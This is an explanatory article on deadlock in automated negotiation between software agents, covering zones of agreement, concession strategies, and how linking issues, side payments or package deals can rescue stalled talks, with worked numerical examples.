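# Negotiation impasse and issue linkage: how adding a linked issue can rescue a deadlocked automated negotiation

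## When is an agreement possible, and what counts as a deadlock?

Automated negotiation is bargaining by computer programs, called agents, on behalf of people or organisations, called principals. Each agent makes offers and decides whether to accept the offers it receives. Researchers have built such agents for electronic markets, for supply chains and for dividing work inside companies. *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) describes a system at British Telecom that prepared quotations for customers who wanted a network. The system's customer-service agent bargained with the agents of outside firms over the job of checking the customer's credit, and with the design department's agent over the time and quality of the network design.

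An issue is a matter that the parties must settle. The main issues in the credit-checking job were the price, the penalty for breaking the contract, the quality of the work and the deadline. A package is an offer that fixes a value for every issue.

A negotiation between agents is in deadlock, or at an impasse, when neither party will accept any offer that the other is willing to make. One remedy is issue linkage, in which the parties add a second issue and make the settlement of one depend on the settlement of the other, hoping that the two together will allow a deal that neither allowed alone. In *Tasks for Agent-Based Negotiation Teams*, a review of agents that bargain as a group, Sanchez-Anguix, Julian and colleagues (2016) describe linkage as a possible way out of a deadlock. They add that it can also reduce the set of possible agreements, and that research on automated negotiation has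 largely neglected it because most models keep the list of issues fixed throughout. Whether a new issue helps depends on what is causing the deadlock, so we first need to know when two parties can agree at all.

### One contract, one price

Suppose two agents, one for a seller and one for a buyer, bargain only over the price of a year of web hosting. The seller has another customer who will pay 100 for the same capacity, and the buyer can get an equally good service elsewhere for 90. These are their no-deal outcomes, meaning what each party gets if the talks fail. A party's no-deal outcome determines its reservation value, the worst terms it would accept rather than take that outcome. The seller's agent therefore needs at least 100, and the buyer's agent will pay at most 90.

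The zone of agreement is the set of deals that both parties prefer to the no-deal outcome. Here it is empty, because no price is both at least 100 and at most 90, and the gap is 10. *Negotiation Impasses* (Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla, 2022), a review of management research on failed talks, gives an example in which a deal is possible. A seller who would accept as little as $200 and a buyer who would pay up to $230 have a zone $30 wide.

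The joint surplus is the sum of the parties' gains from a deal, in money, against the no-deal outcome. At a price *p* the hosting firm gains *p* − 100 and the company gains 90 − *p*, so the joint surplus is

$$(p - 100) + (90 - p) = -10.$$

No choice of price can help, because the price only moves money from one party to the other and leaves their combined gain unchanged. At 95 each party loses 5, and at 100 the buyer bears the whole loss of 10. If the buyer's fallback cost 110 instead, the combined gain would be +10, and any price between 100 and 110 would leave both parties at least as well off as no deal.

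Money gained is the simplest case of a utility, a number that measures how much a party values an outcome. When a negotiation covers several issues, an agent needs a way to combine their values into one utility. Faratin and colleagues used a weighted sum, in which the agent scores each issue from 0 to 1 and the weights add up to 1. If price has a weight of 0.7 and delivery date 0.3, a package that scores 0.4 on price and 0.9 on delivery has a utility of 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55.

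A deal is Pareto-efficient if no change to it would benefit one party without hurting the other. When price is the only issue, every price is Pareto-efficient, because raising it hurts the buyer and lowering it hurts the seller. With several issues, a deal can be inefficient, because the parties may settle on one package when both would have preferred another. In the hosting case, the no-deal outcome is Pareto-efficient because any price would leave at least one party worse off than walking away.

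Writers on automated negotiation use "reservation value" in two ways. *An Autonomous Negotiating Agent Framework with Reinforcement Learning Based Strategies* (2021) defines it as the utility a negotiator receives when the talks fail. Faratin and colleagues use it for the last acceptable value on a single issue. The two definitions imply the same limit when price is the only issue, but they can differ when there are several. A seller's agent with a separate floor of 100 on price must refuse a package at 99 however good the rest of it is, while an agent that compares the whole package with its no-deal outcome may accept. Separate limits on each issue can therefore create deadlocks that the agent's principal has no reason to want.

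### Offers, deadlines and concessions

Most two-party negotiating agents take turns making offers. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) describe the procedure in lecture slides, following a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein. One agent makes an offer, the other accepts or rejects it, and after a rejection the second agent makes its own offer. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) still treats these alternating offers as the standard for two parties. Most versions add a deadline, in rounds or in clock time, and some let an agent walk away early. Wooldridge and colleagues point out that the agents can keep rejecting offers, in which case each gets its no-deal outcome.

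An agent also needs a rule for how fast to concede. Faratin and colleagues proposed one that many later designs build on. A buyer's agent with opening price *m*, limit *M* and deadline *T* offers, at time *t*,

$$x(t) = m + \alpha(t)\,(M - m), \qquad \alpha(t) = \kappa + (1-\kappa)\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The constant κ sets how much of the range the agent gives away in its first offer, and β sets how quickly it concedes after that. An agent with β below 1 concedes little until time has almost run out (a Boulware tactic), while one with β above 1 concedes early (a Conceder tactic). Suppose the buyer in the hosting talks starts at 60 and has a limit of 90, with ten rounds and κ = 0. Halfway through, it offers 60.9 if β is 0.2, 75 if β is 1, and 86.1 if β is 5. A seller's agent uses the same formula to lower its price. Each agent accepts as soon as the other's offer is worth at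 least as much to it as the counter-offer it was about to send.

By the deadline, α equals 1 and the agent offers its reservation value. So two agents that follow this rule and share a deadline will reach a deal whenever the zone of agreement is not empty, provided the last round leaves time to accept. If the seller's minimum is 100 and the buyer's maximum is 90, the zone is empty and they end 10 apart.

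Faratin and colleagues also described tactics that respond to the supply of a resource. For example, the more partners are bargaining with an agent, the less pressure it is under to concede to any one of them. Other tactics imitate the opponent. Under relative tit-for-tat, an agent repeats, in percentage terms, the concession that the other side made a few steps earlier. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites the functions as the direct inspiration for its protocol for agents that run on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots.

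How firm should an agent be? Lopes, Wooldridge and Novais (2008), in *Negotiation among autonomous computational agents*, repeat a finding from research on people: negotiators who demand too much often fail to agree, and those who demand too little agree on poor terms. Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag (2024), in *A Negotiator's Backup Plan*, made the trade-off exact. If an offer is worth *u* to the agent, the other side will accept it with probability *a*, and no deal is worth *r*, then a single offer has the expected utility

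$$a\,u + (1-a)\,r.$$

In an example from Florijn and colleagues, Bo has time to propose one restaurant to a friend, Ace. Fast food is worth 0.3 to Bo, and Ace will accept it with probability 0.9. Italian is worth 0.5, with probability 0.4, and sushi is worth 0.9, with probability 0.2. If having no dinner is worth nothing, fast food has the highest expected value, at 0.27, against 0.20 for Italian and 0.18 for sushi. If Bo instead has a meal worth 0.2 in the freezer, the expected values rise to 0.34 for sushi, 0.32 for Italian and 0.29 for fast food, so Bo should propose sushi. Bo's best offer now fails with probability 0.8 instead of 0.1, but its expected value is higher. The same logic holds over many rounds, for which Florijn and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the best sequence of offers. An agent with a good fallback should therefore end in deadlock more often than an agent without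 one.

### Why talks get stuck

In the hosting example no acceptable deal exists, because the joint surplus is −10 at every price, even if the agents are patient, honest and perfectly informed. They can only change the no-deal outcomes, change what they are bargaining about, or stop negotiating.

Other deadlocks happen even when an acceptable deal exists. Suppose the buyer's limit is 110, so any price from 100 to 110 would suit both parties, and the buyer's agent concedes late, with β at one third and a deadline of ten rounds. If the seller's agent has to leave after round eight, the best offer it has seen is 85.6, and time runs out before they reach a deal. Imitation can produce the same result without any deadline pressure, since two agents that only copy each other's concessions will both stop conceding once either of them does. Faratin and colleagues built a random element into one of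 their imitative tactics partly so that agents could escape such deadlocks.

Schweinsberg and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment by Ghosh in which people bargained through a computer. Some participants received each counter-offer at once, while others waited 45 seconds for it. Talks ended in impasse 14% of the time without the delay and 46% of the time with it. Both groups had a zone of agreement, because Ghosh had given them a wide range of deals that were better for both sides than an impasse. The delay alone more than tripled the rate of failure.

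The parties can also miss a possible deal because neither knows the other's reservation value. Suppose the seller's agent knows only that the buyer's limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 90 and 150, and that it has time for one last offer. The buyer accepts a price *p* with probability (150 − *p*)/60, which gives the seller a gain of *p* − 100. The expected gain, (*p* − 100)(150 − *p*)/60, is largest at a price of 125, where it is about 10.4; at 105 it is 3.75. So the agent asks for 125, and a buyer with a limit of 110 refuses, even though a price between 100 and 110 would have suited both. A mutually acceptable price exists in five cases out of six, but the seller's best offer succeeds in only five out of twelve.

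In the time-limited case, a longer deadline or a quicker rule would have solved the problem. Here, the seller's agent has made no mistake and would make the same offer again. The buyer's agent can't solve the problem by announcing that its limit is 110, because a buyer with a limit of 150 would gain by announcing the same thing. Economists have proved that, under broad conditions, no bargaining procedure can overcome this obstacle without an outside subsidy.

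Distrust of the goods has a similar effect. A company that would pay 110 for reliable hosting, but sees a one in four chance that the service will fail and be worth nothing, should pay no more than 82.5. If the hosting firm knows its service is sound, the buyer's doubt rules out a deal that would benefit both sides. Schweinsberg and colleagues cite experiments by Morris and co-workers on negotiation at a distance, in which a friendly phone call between the parties cut the rate of impasse from 60% to 40%. A friendly call does not change a price limit, so an empty zone cannot explain all of those impasses.

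### What researchers mean by "impasse"

Definitions of impasse disagree about when one begins. *The Evolution of Negotiation and Impasse in Two-Party Multi-issue Bargaining* (Lopes, Novais and Coelho, 2008), which also models an agent that adds an issue, defines impasse as a state of the talks with "no apparent quick or easy resolution". The parties cannot create deals that satisfy their aspirations, useful communication stops, and they see no way to make their positions compatible. Because this definition depends on aspirations and beliefs, it can apply whether or not a deal is possible. A seller who will accept no less than 100 and a buyer who will pay up to 110 could agree, but they are in an impasse if each holds out for a far better price. The same seller is also in an impasse with a buyer who will pay no more than 90, because no price is acceptable to both.

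Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues define a negotiation impasse as a situation in which the parties are unable to agree and the prospects of an agreement are very poor. This too is a state in the middle of the talks, but it depends on a forecast, so a program that applied the definition would need to estimate the chance of a deal and declare a deadlock when the estimate fell below a threshold. Because they write about teams, they also allow for conflict inside one party. For example, a group of travellers may be unable to agree on how to split the costs of a trip while the travel agency waits for their answer.

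Schweinsberg and colleagues define an impasse as one or both parties discontinuing the interaction, either because at least one of them prefers no agreement or because they could not reach an agreement that would have benefited them. They present this as an improvement on older definitions, such as "when negotiators do not reach an agreement", which describe the result but not what the parties wanted. Two agents that keep repeating the same offers with five rounds left are in an impasse by the 2008 and 2016 definitions, but not yet by this one. The earlier definitions are the useful ones for an agent deciding whether to add an issue, because a new issue cannot help once the parties have left. Counting failed negotiations requires the later definition.

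Schweinsberg and colleagues use their definition to classify impasses by motive. An impasse is wanted if both parties see a benefit in having no deal, forced if only one does, and unwanted if neither does. They asked people about their most recent negotiation that had ended without agreement, and 17% described a wanted impasse, 39% a forced one and 44% an unwanted one. These percentages are a rough guide at best, because respondents relied on memory and had to guess what the other party wanted.

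The classification rests on the claim that a party can prefer an impasse even when the zone of agreement is not empty. Whether this is possible depends on what the no-deal outcome includes, since the zone as defined above contains exactly the deals that both parties prefer to no deal. Schweinsberg and colleagues mention negotiators who walk away to look tough to the rest of the market. Suppose the company could pay up to 110 for hosting, but expects that refusing will earn it a reputation worth 15 in later talks. It will then pay at most 95, and since the seller's limit is 100, the zone is empty. An observer who counts only the money in this contract would see a zone from 100 to 110 and find the refusal puzzling.

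The classification is still useful when people negotiate, because outsiders rarely know everything a party cares about. A software agent considers only what is in its utility function, so what to include is a design decision. If the function leaves out reputation, the agent will sign a contract at 105 that its principal would have turned down.

### Conflict in the monotonic concession protocol

Computer scientists also have a formal version of deadlock, in which the rules of the negotiation determine exactly when it has failed. *Bilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) credits the name "monotonic concession protocol" to a 1994 book by Rosenschein and Zlotkin and traces the ideas to the 1950s. *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) gives the rules in full.

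The agents negotiate over a finite set of deals. One of these, the conflict deal, represents failed talks and gives both agents a utility of 0, and no deal gives either agent a negative utility. In each round, both agents make a proposal at the same time. They may propose any deal in the first round. After that, each agent either concedes, by proposing a deal that is strictly better for the other agent, or repeats its last proposal. The agents agree when one of them proposes a deal that the other rates at least as highly as its own current proposal. If neither agent concedes in a round, the talks end in the conflict deal. The talks always end because the set of deals is finite and each concession moves up the other agent's ranking.

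A conflict occurs when the agents stand still, regardless of why they did so or whether a deal was available. In the original hosting problem, with limits of 100 and 90, every price gives at least one agent a negative utility, so the negotiation set contains only the conflict deal. When the set does contain a deal worth more than 0 to both agents, a conflict means that they have missed it.

Which agent should concede? The usual answer comes from the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen. Each agent compares what it would lose by accepting the other's proposal with what it would lose by causing conflict. For agent *i*, with its own proposal *x*ᵢ and the other's proposal *x*ⱼ, the willingness to risk conflict is

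$$Z_i = \frac{u_i(x_i) - u_i(x_j)}{u_i(x_i)},$$

and the agent with the lower value concedes. Let the limits be 100 and 110, let prices be whole numbers, and let the seller's agent ask 109 while the buyer's offers 102. The seller's agent would have a gain of 9 from its own proposal and 2 from the other's, so its value is 7/9, or 0.78. The buyer's has 8 and 1, which gives 7/8, or 0.88. The seller's agent concedes, and by just enough that the next move falls to the buyer's. A request of 107 does it, since the values are then 0.71 and 0.63. If both agents keep to this rule, they finish at the deal with the largest product of utilities, here a price of 105 with a product of 25.

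Even so, conflict can occur one step before the end. If the buyer's limit is changed to 111 and the agents stand at 106 and 105, both values are 1/6, and the rule tells both agents to concede. But each agent does better by holding its offer if the other concedes, because it then gets its own price for certain instead of by coin toss. If both reason like this, both refuse, and they lose a joint surplus of 11 over a difference of 1. Endriss notes that a randomized strategy can remove the incentive to deviate, but reduces efficiency.

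Endriss uses "deadlock" in another sense, for a point at which no agent can make a legal concession although the agents have neither agreed nor reached a conflict. This cannot happen with two agents, because adopting the other's proposal is always a legal concession, but it can happen with three or more under some definitions of a concession to a group. For example, agents can become deadlocked if a concession must harm none of the other agents and help at least one.

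### What an agent can learn from the offers

Under this protocol, as Endriss points out, each agent needs only its own utility function to check that the other's new proposal is a true concession. The check shows that the other side has moved, but not how much further it could go. Faratin and colleagues' British Telecom agents likewise did not know at the outset whether an agreement was possible. They wrote that in many cases the negotiation itself serves to find out whether a common range exists.

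In the hosting example, the seller's agent may learn little from the buyer's offers. The agent has a floor of 100 and faces one of two possible buyers. Both open at 60, have ten rounds and follow the formula of Faratin and colleagues with κ = 0. The first has a limit of 90 and β = 1/2, and the second has a limit of 110 and β = 1/3.

| Round | Offer from the buyer with limit 90 | Offer from the buyer with limit 110 |
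|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 61.2 | 60.4 |
| 4 | 64.8 | 63.2 |
| 6 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| 8 | 79.2 | 85.6 |
| 10 | 90.0 | 110.0 |

For the first six rounds the offers never differ by more than 1.6, and the buyer with room for a deal looks like the tougher of the two. The offers separate towards the end only because both buyers follow the formula all the way to their limits. A buyer that can pay 110 but stops at 90 as a bluff makes the same last offer as a buyer that cannot pay more than 90. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues describe a more extreme case, the sit-and-wait strategy, in which each agent opens with the best offer for itself, concedes nothing until its private deadline, and then offers its reservation value. Until then, its offers stay the same whatever its limit is.

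Hard bargaining of this kind often gets better results. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that Green and Plunkett trained neural-network agents on records of eBay price haggling. The agents did better than human buyers by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer. A capable opponent with plenty of room to concede will therefore tend to make offers like those expected from an opponent with none.

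So the agent needs evidence from outside the offers, and much of it is available before the talks start. If the seller's agent has data showing that a rival sells equivalent hosting for 90, it can infer that no sensible buyer will pay much more, whatever the offers look like. Market conditions such as the number of competing buyers and sellers and the prices of recent deals directly affect what each side gets if the talks fail, and the opponent's tactics cannot hide them.

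Base rates matter as well. If both buyers in the example above were equally likely at the start, an offer of 70.8 in round six leaves them equally likely. Schweinsberg and colleagues cite an analysis of 25 million eBay negotiations, 55% of which ended in impasse. They also compare the zones in standard classroom exercises, 72% to 100%, with those in real car purchases, around 5%. An agent tuned on exercises with wide zones will learn that a stubborn opponent is usually bluffing, which would often be wrong in the car market.

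An agent can learn more from the offers themselves by using an opponent model, which is an estimate of the other party's preferences. The review by Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues covers several, including one that uses Bayesian learning to estimate how the opponent ranks and weights the issues, and one that predicts future concessions and adapts to them. Such models must assume something about the opponent's tactics. The seller's agent could work out the limit of 90 from any single offer after the first if it knew that its opponent used a β of one half, but not if β were unknown.

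Florijn and colleagues observe that when offers cost nothing, leaving early is irrational, because a further offer can only help. An opponent that stays until the deadline therefore reveals nothing by staying. If each round costs money, staying is a sign that the opponent expects to gain. In either case, an early exit suggests that it has something better to do.

The seller's agent can also test whether an agreement is possible by asking for 100, its own reservation value, in the last round. A buyer that refuses has no later round to hope for, so a refusal is strong evidence that the zone of agreement was empty. An acceptance shows that it wasn't, but the seller gives up its whole share of the surplus. A neutral program that received both limits in confidence could avoid this loss, if the parties reported them truthfully. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues reject that solution for the similar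 problem of coordinating a team, partly for privacy and partly because members could exaggerate their preferences to their own benefit.

### When no deal is the right result

If the hosting talks fail, the firm sells its capacity for 100 and the company buys hosting for 90. If they agree on 95 instead, each is 5 worse off, so both agents would harm their principals by closing the deal. Richard Shell, who teaches negotiation at the Wharton business school, calls impasse "part of the game" and not a sign of failure (quoted in Wharton Executive Education, 2025).

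Schweinsberg and colleagues describe an agreement bias, a tendency to accept deals that are worse than the available alternative, and argue that research has encouraged it. In the first of two studies, 29% of negotiations ended in impasse. In the second, the researchers told participants that their goal was to negotiate an agreement worth as many points as possible, with a minimum of 100, and the impasse rate dropped to 1.15%. In a separate meta-analysis, 63.7% of the effects came from experiments that paid participants only if they reached an agreement.

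Scoring software agents in training or tests by the share of talks that end in a deal can be a mistake, because sometimes no deal is acceptable to both sides. For the same reason, a high deadlock rate reported for a language model isn't necessarily a sign of poor negotiation. A 40% rate is excellent if no acceptable deal existed in 40% of the talks and those were the talks that failed. It is better to score a failed negotiation at the value of the party's no-deal outcome, where the experiment specifies one. Of the 1,015 studies that Schweinsberg and colleagues coded, 19 did so.

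The seller that asked for 125 is harder to judge. Its offer was the best available given what it knew, so the risk of deadlock was reasonable. But the buyer's limit turned out to be 110, and the two parties together lost a surplus of 10. Whether the deadlock was correct depends on whether the designer cares about the seller's interests or the pair's. An agent that works for one principal will keep producing such failures.

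A deadlock can also result from poorly founded reservation values. Schweinsberg and colleagues cite a study of school pay talks in which teachers' unions compared their demands with the best-paid districts, while school boards compared their offers with lower-paid ones. Such self-serving comparisons can shift the two sides' limits until no deal is acceptable to both, and an automated agent uses whatever limit its principal gives it. Impasses are also more frequent when people pay a representative to negotiate for them, partly because the fee shrinks the zone of possible agreement. If a seller's limit is 100 and a buyer's is 110, a fee of 6 for each side changes the limits to 106 and 104, so no agreement is possible.

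The limits can also change during a negotiation. A company whose cheaper supplier raises its price from 90 to 110 during the talks has a reason to resume negotiating. Florijn and colleagues suggest that an agent could treat its other ongoing negotiations as a fallback that will succeed only with some probability, and this fallback changes each time one of those negotiations succeeds or fails. If the limits stay at 100 and 90 and price is the only issue, the two hosting agents should end the negotiation without a contract.

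## How can adding an issue create an agreement where there was none?

Suppose the buyer's agent in the hosting talks proposes a two-year contract. The hosting firm's other customer will commit for only one year, so the longer contract would save the firm the cost of finding a replacement and reduce the risk of idle servers. The firm values this at 25 for each year of the contract. The buyer would give up the freedom to switch after twelve months, which it values at 8 a year. Prices are still per year.

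The seller's agent needed at least 100 for a one-year contract but can accept 75 a year for two years. The buyer's agent would pay up to 90 for one year and up to 82 a year for two. Any price from 75 to 82 a year now suits both parties. At 78, the seller gains 78 − 75 = 3 a year and the buyer gains 82 − 78 = 4. Neither party's outside option has changed. The longer term made agreement possible because it lowered the seller's minimum price by 25 and the buyer's maximum by only 8.

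### How much the new issue must be worth

The example follows a general rule. For each issue *k*, let *s*ₖ be what the seller gains from settling it and *b*ₖ what the buyer gains, in money and before any payment. Supplying the service gives the seller −100, because it turns away its other customer, and gives the buyer 90, because it no longer has to pay for the alternative. The longer term gives them 25 and −8. At a price *p*, the seller agrees if *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *p* is at least zero, and the buyer agrees if *b*₁ + *b*₂ − *p* is at least zero. An acceptable price therefore has to satisfy

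$$-(s_1+s_2) \;\le\; p \;\le\; b_1+b_2,$$

and such a price exists exactly when

$$(s_1+b_1)+(s_2+b_2)\;\ge\;0.$$

The two brackets are the joint surpluses of the two issues, here −10 and 17. Their sum, 7, is also the width of the zone of agreement. If the sum were zero, a single price would leave both parties indifferent between the deal and walking away. Each additional issue adds its own bracket to the sum.

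Under the rule, a new issue in the hosting talks has to contribute at least 10, no matter which party benefits. If the longer term were worth 25 to the buyer and cost the seller 8, the seller's minimum would rise to 108 and the buyer's maximum to 115, and the zone would again be 7 wide. An issue worth 25 to one party that costs the other 16 contributes only 9, so the talks would stay in deadlock.

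The derivation assumes that the values of the issues add up, that the buyer can pay, and that a unit of money is worth the same to both parties. Two issues can interact, for instance if a longer contract makes the buyer's move to the new host cheaper. The agents then have to value the package as a whole.

The longer term has no value without the hosting contract. Suppose the second issue were instead a separate contract for staff training, with the same joint surplus of 17. A package of hosting and training would have a surplus of 7 and would be acceptable to both sides, but the parties could share 17 by signing the training contract alone and leaving the hosting to others. When the parties can pay each other and the issues are independent, linking a losing issue to a winning one produces a deal on the losing issue but reduces their combined gain. An agent that looked for any acceptable package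 would make this mistake.

### When money cannot change hands

Much of the theory of linkage comes from the study of negotiations between governments, which are more likely to compensate each other in kind than in cash, according to Just and Netanyahu (2000) in *The importance of structure in linking games*. Tollison and Willett (1979) argued in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* that most of the well-known proposals to link issues in the 1970s were attempts by a country to use its power in one area to get its way in another. They proposed mutual interest as a second reason for linkage, drawing on the economic theory of exchange. Two people with different tastes can both gain by swapping goods, and two governments with different priorities can both gain by swapping concessions, so linkage should allow governments to complete more agreements.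 According to a student paper by Vaaßen, where there are no side payments (money or other transfers that compensate a party for accepting a deal), linkage can remove obstacles that come from how an agreement distributes its gains.

Suppose that a company's sales and design departments negotiate through agents and cannot pay each other. The sales agent asks design to rush its quotations, which would mean a gain of 5 for sales and a loss of 2 for design. The design agent asks sales to collect fuller technical data from customers, which would mean a gain of 6 for design and a loss of 3 for sales. Each agent refuses the other's request because its department would lose by agreeing. If they agree to both requests together, sales gains 5 − 3 = 2 and design gains 6 − 2 = 4.

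Now suppose design wants a smaller favour from sales, which is to forward each contract the day it is signed. This is worth 1 to design and −1 to sales.

| Package | Sales | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed quotations | +5 | −2 | Design refuses |
| Fuller customer data | −3 | +6 | Sales refuses |
| Rushed quotations and fuller data | +2 | +4 | Both accept |
| Same-day contracts | −1 | +1 | Sales refuses |
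| Rushed quotations and same-day contracts | +4 | −1 | Design refuses |
| Two-fifths of quotations rushed, and same-day contracts | +1 | +0.2 | Both accept |

The package of rushed quotations and same-day contracts has a joint surplus of 3, so it would pass the rule for deals with money. Sales could pay design 2 and both would gain. Without a payment, design is still 1 worse off than with no deal, so it refuses. When money can't change hands, a positive joint surplus is not enough, because each party's gains have to cover its own losses. Just and Netanyahu make a related point, that linking works when the issues have "compensating asymmetry of similar magnitude".

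The last row of the table shows how the two departments can still make a deal if they can settle an issue in part. If design rushes a fraction *α* of the quotations and sales forwards a fraction *β* of the contracts on the same day, sales gains 5*α* − *β* and design gains *β* − 2*α*. Both gain whenever *β* is between 2 and 5 times *α*. If forwarding all the contracts on the same day lowered sales' payoff by 3 instead of 1, sales would gain only when *β* was less than 5/3 of *α*, but design would still need *β* to be more than twice *α*. No partial deal would then benefit both, although the joint surplus of the full package would still be +1.

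Models of linkage differ on whether they allow such adjustments. Stein (1980), in *The Politics of Linkage*, used games in which two governments have two options each. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, objected that these games limit the analysis to two parties with two choices each, and preferred a graphical method that also covers issues with a continuous range of settlements. In the table, the parties found a deal only when they could settle an issue in part, which suggests that the objection matters.

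Sebenius treated the issues and parties in a negotiation as things that negotiators choose, and analyzed the effects of adding or removing them. Adding an issue can produce joint gains that create or enlarge a zone of agreement, as in the two examples above. It can also let one side gain through the use of power, or shrink or even destroy the zone, which a later section covers.

Linkage can also break a deadlock when the parties care equally about both issues. Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, models a president who proposes policies that either Congress or a foreign government can veto, leaving the existing policies in place. On both issues, policy runs from 0, which the foreign government wants, to 1, which Congress wants, and the president wants 0.5. The current policies are 0.75 on the first issue and 0.25 on the second. Congress will veto a move to 0.5 on the first issue, and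 the foreign government will veto a move to 0.5 on the second. But both will accept the two moves as a package. Musgrave measures each player's dissatisfaction as the straight-line distance between the policies and its ideal point, and the package cuts that distance from 0.79 to 0.71 for both.

The result depends on using straight-line distance, because a step towards a player's goal then counts for more on an issue where the player is far from the goal than on one where the player is close. Congress therefore gains more on the second issue than it loses on the first. If the players added up their distances on the two issues instead, Congress would be 1.0 away from its goals both before and after the package, so it would have no reason to accept.

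Horstmann, Markusen and Robles (2001), in *Multi-Issue Bargaining and Linked Agendas*, compare linkage with trade between countries. In David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, each country gains by exporting what it makes at the lower relative cost. In the paper's model, each party has a "comparative interest" in one issue and gives way on the other. In one example, a large country is ten times the size of a small one, both charge tariffs of 50%, and the small country's pollution drifts into the large one. The small country never gains from cleaning up its pollution, and the large one never gains from a mutual cut in tariffs, so separate talks change nothing. In linked talks, the countries agree on free trade and a clean-up, and both are better off. Horstmann and colleagues conclude that a country should not refuse to discuss an issue just because it cannot gain from that issue alone.

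Linking two issues that already benefit both parties does not by itself create new value. Just and Netanyahu studied pairs of prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. They compared the outcomes available when the parties play the two games separately with those available when they play them as one. Linking lets a party accept a loss in one game in return for a gain in the other. If the two games have similar payoffs, however, cooperation in both is available without linkage, and linkage adds only outcomes that favour one party much more than full cooperation does.

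### Side payments and trades already on the table

A side payment would also have produced an agreement between the two departments. Sales could have paid design 3 for the rushed quotations, leaving sales with a gain of 2 and design with a gain of 1. Linkage can therefore serve as a payment in kind, which is useful when an agent has no authority to spend money or when its principal is a government unwilling to pay cash.

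Unlike cash, payment in kind can create value as well as transfer it. When sales provides fuller customer data, it loses 3 and design gains 6, whereas a cash payment of 3 would give design only 3. But money can be divided to reach any split the parties like, while a linked issue may not be divisible. If the departments could pay each other in cash, they would do best to settle both issues, and would not need to make one depend on the other.

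Linkage can also help sustain an agreement. According to Just and Netanyahu, countries with no outside enforcer can use a second issue to make credible threats against defection. If one stops cooperating on water, for example, the other can stop cooperating on trade. Economists disagree about how much this adds. Horstmann and colleagues report that Spagnolo found linked treaties easier to enforce because they allow harsher punishments, while Bagwell and Staiger found that linking trade to domestic standards brings no benefit that governments couldn't get without it.

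Sebenius warns that linkage can bring unintended complexity, unforeseen connections between issues and a need for more information. According to Vaaßen's summary of Tollison and Willett, linkage also becomes costly when there are many parties, or many interests within each party.

Agents may be able to trade among their existing issues before they add a new one. If the hosting talks had covered both price and contract length from the start, the agents could have found the deal at 78 without adding anything. Odell and Tingley (2013), in a chapter for the American Political Science Association (APSA), describe such trading as a classic remedy. The parties look for issues they rank differently, and each gives up something it values less for something it values more. In the 1980s talks on Namibia, for example, the parties paired the withdrawal of 50,000 Cuban troops with that of 50,000 South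 African troops.

A new issue is necessary only when no package of the existing ones is acceptable to everyone. Odell and Tingley write that a standard response is then to add an issue that benefits the parties who would otherwise lose. When governments planned the Uruguay Round of world trade talks in the 1980s, the European Union and Japan were reluctant to cut farm subsidies. The planners added trade in services, hoping that gains there would offset the concessions on agriculture. Odell and Tingley note that negotiators at that stage often know too little to be certain how a particular set of issues will affect the talks.

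A negotiator can sometimes create a second issue by splitting the first. In 2000 the US Congress refused to pay nearly $1 billion in dues to the United Nations unless the other members cut the American share from 25% to 22% by January 1, 2001. Many countries refused to pay more. Richard Holbrooke, the US ambassador, had his team ask each of them why, and learned that many were willing to pay more but had already fixed their budgets for the coming year. Holbrooke split the question of dues into two issues, the amount and the date. The American share fell by the deadline, the other countries' contributions rose a year later, and the businessman Ted Turner gave $30 million towards the shortfall.

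Adding a party can also close a gap, as Turner's donation shows. Sebenius gives a formal example in which price remains the only issue, but more buyers share the risk of a business for sale. To illustrate, suppose the business will be worth 100 on average. Its owner dislikes risk enough to sell for 90, and a more cautious buyer will pay only 84. If the buyer brings in an identical partner and each takes half, their combined discount for risk falls from 16 to 8. Together they will pay up to 92, which opens a zone of agreement from 90 to 92. With four equal partners, the discount is 4 and the zone runs from 90 to 96.

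### Why the agents must bargain over a package

The trades above work only if each agent can accept a loss on one issue for a gain on another. If the hosting agents insist on settling the price first, they will never reach contract length, because no price for a one-year contract is acceptable to both. If they start with the length, the buyer's agent has to accept a cost of 8 with no assurance of a lower price. An agent that keeps a separate floor of 100 on price, like the one in the previous section, will refuse even the package at 78.

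Settling one issue early can rule out useful trades even when the talks are not in deadlock. The Program on Negotiation's *Value Creation in Negotiation* gives the example of a customer and a supplier who fix the price per unit at the start. They can no longer trade small price concessions for better terms on delivery, contract length or dispute handling.

Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2006), in *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines*, compared three negotiation procedures for software agents. In a package deal, every offer covers all the issues, and the other agent must accept or reject it whole. In simultaneous negotiation, the agents discuss the issues at the same time but separately, and in sequential negotiation, one after another. In the model, each issue is a pie of size 1 that two agents must divide before a deadline. The pies shrink in every round without agreement, and both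 agents get nothing if they never agree.

In one example, two agents divide three pies over two rounds, and the pies shrink by half after the first round. The agent that moves first values the pies at 1, 2 and 3, and the other values them at 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If the second agent rejects the opening offer, it can take everything that is left in the second round, which is worth half of 1.75, or 0.875, to it. So the first agent must offer it a package worth 0.875 while giving up as little of its own value as possible. For each unit of value the second agent receives, the first agent gives up 1 unit with the first pie, 4 with the second and 12 with the third. It therefore gives away 0.875 of the first pie and keeps the rest, for a total of 5.125.

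If the agents negotiate the third pie separately, the first agent has to give away half of it. It loses 1.5 in value, while the other agent gains only 0.125. The first agent ends up with 3.75, and the second still has 0.875. If they negotiate each of the three pies separately, the first agent's total falls to 3. In this example, the whole gain from bundling goes to the agent that moves first.

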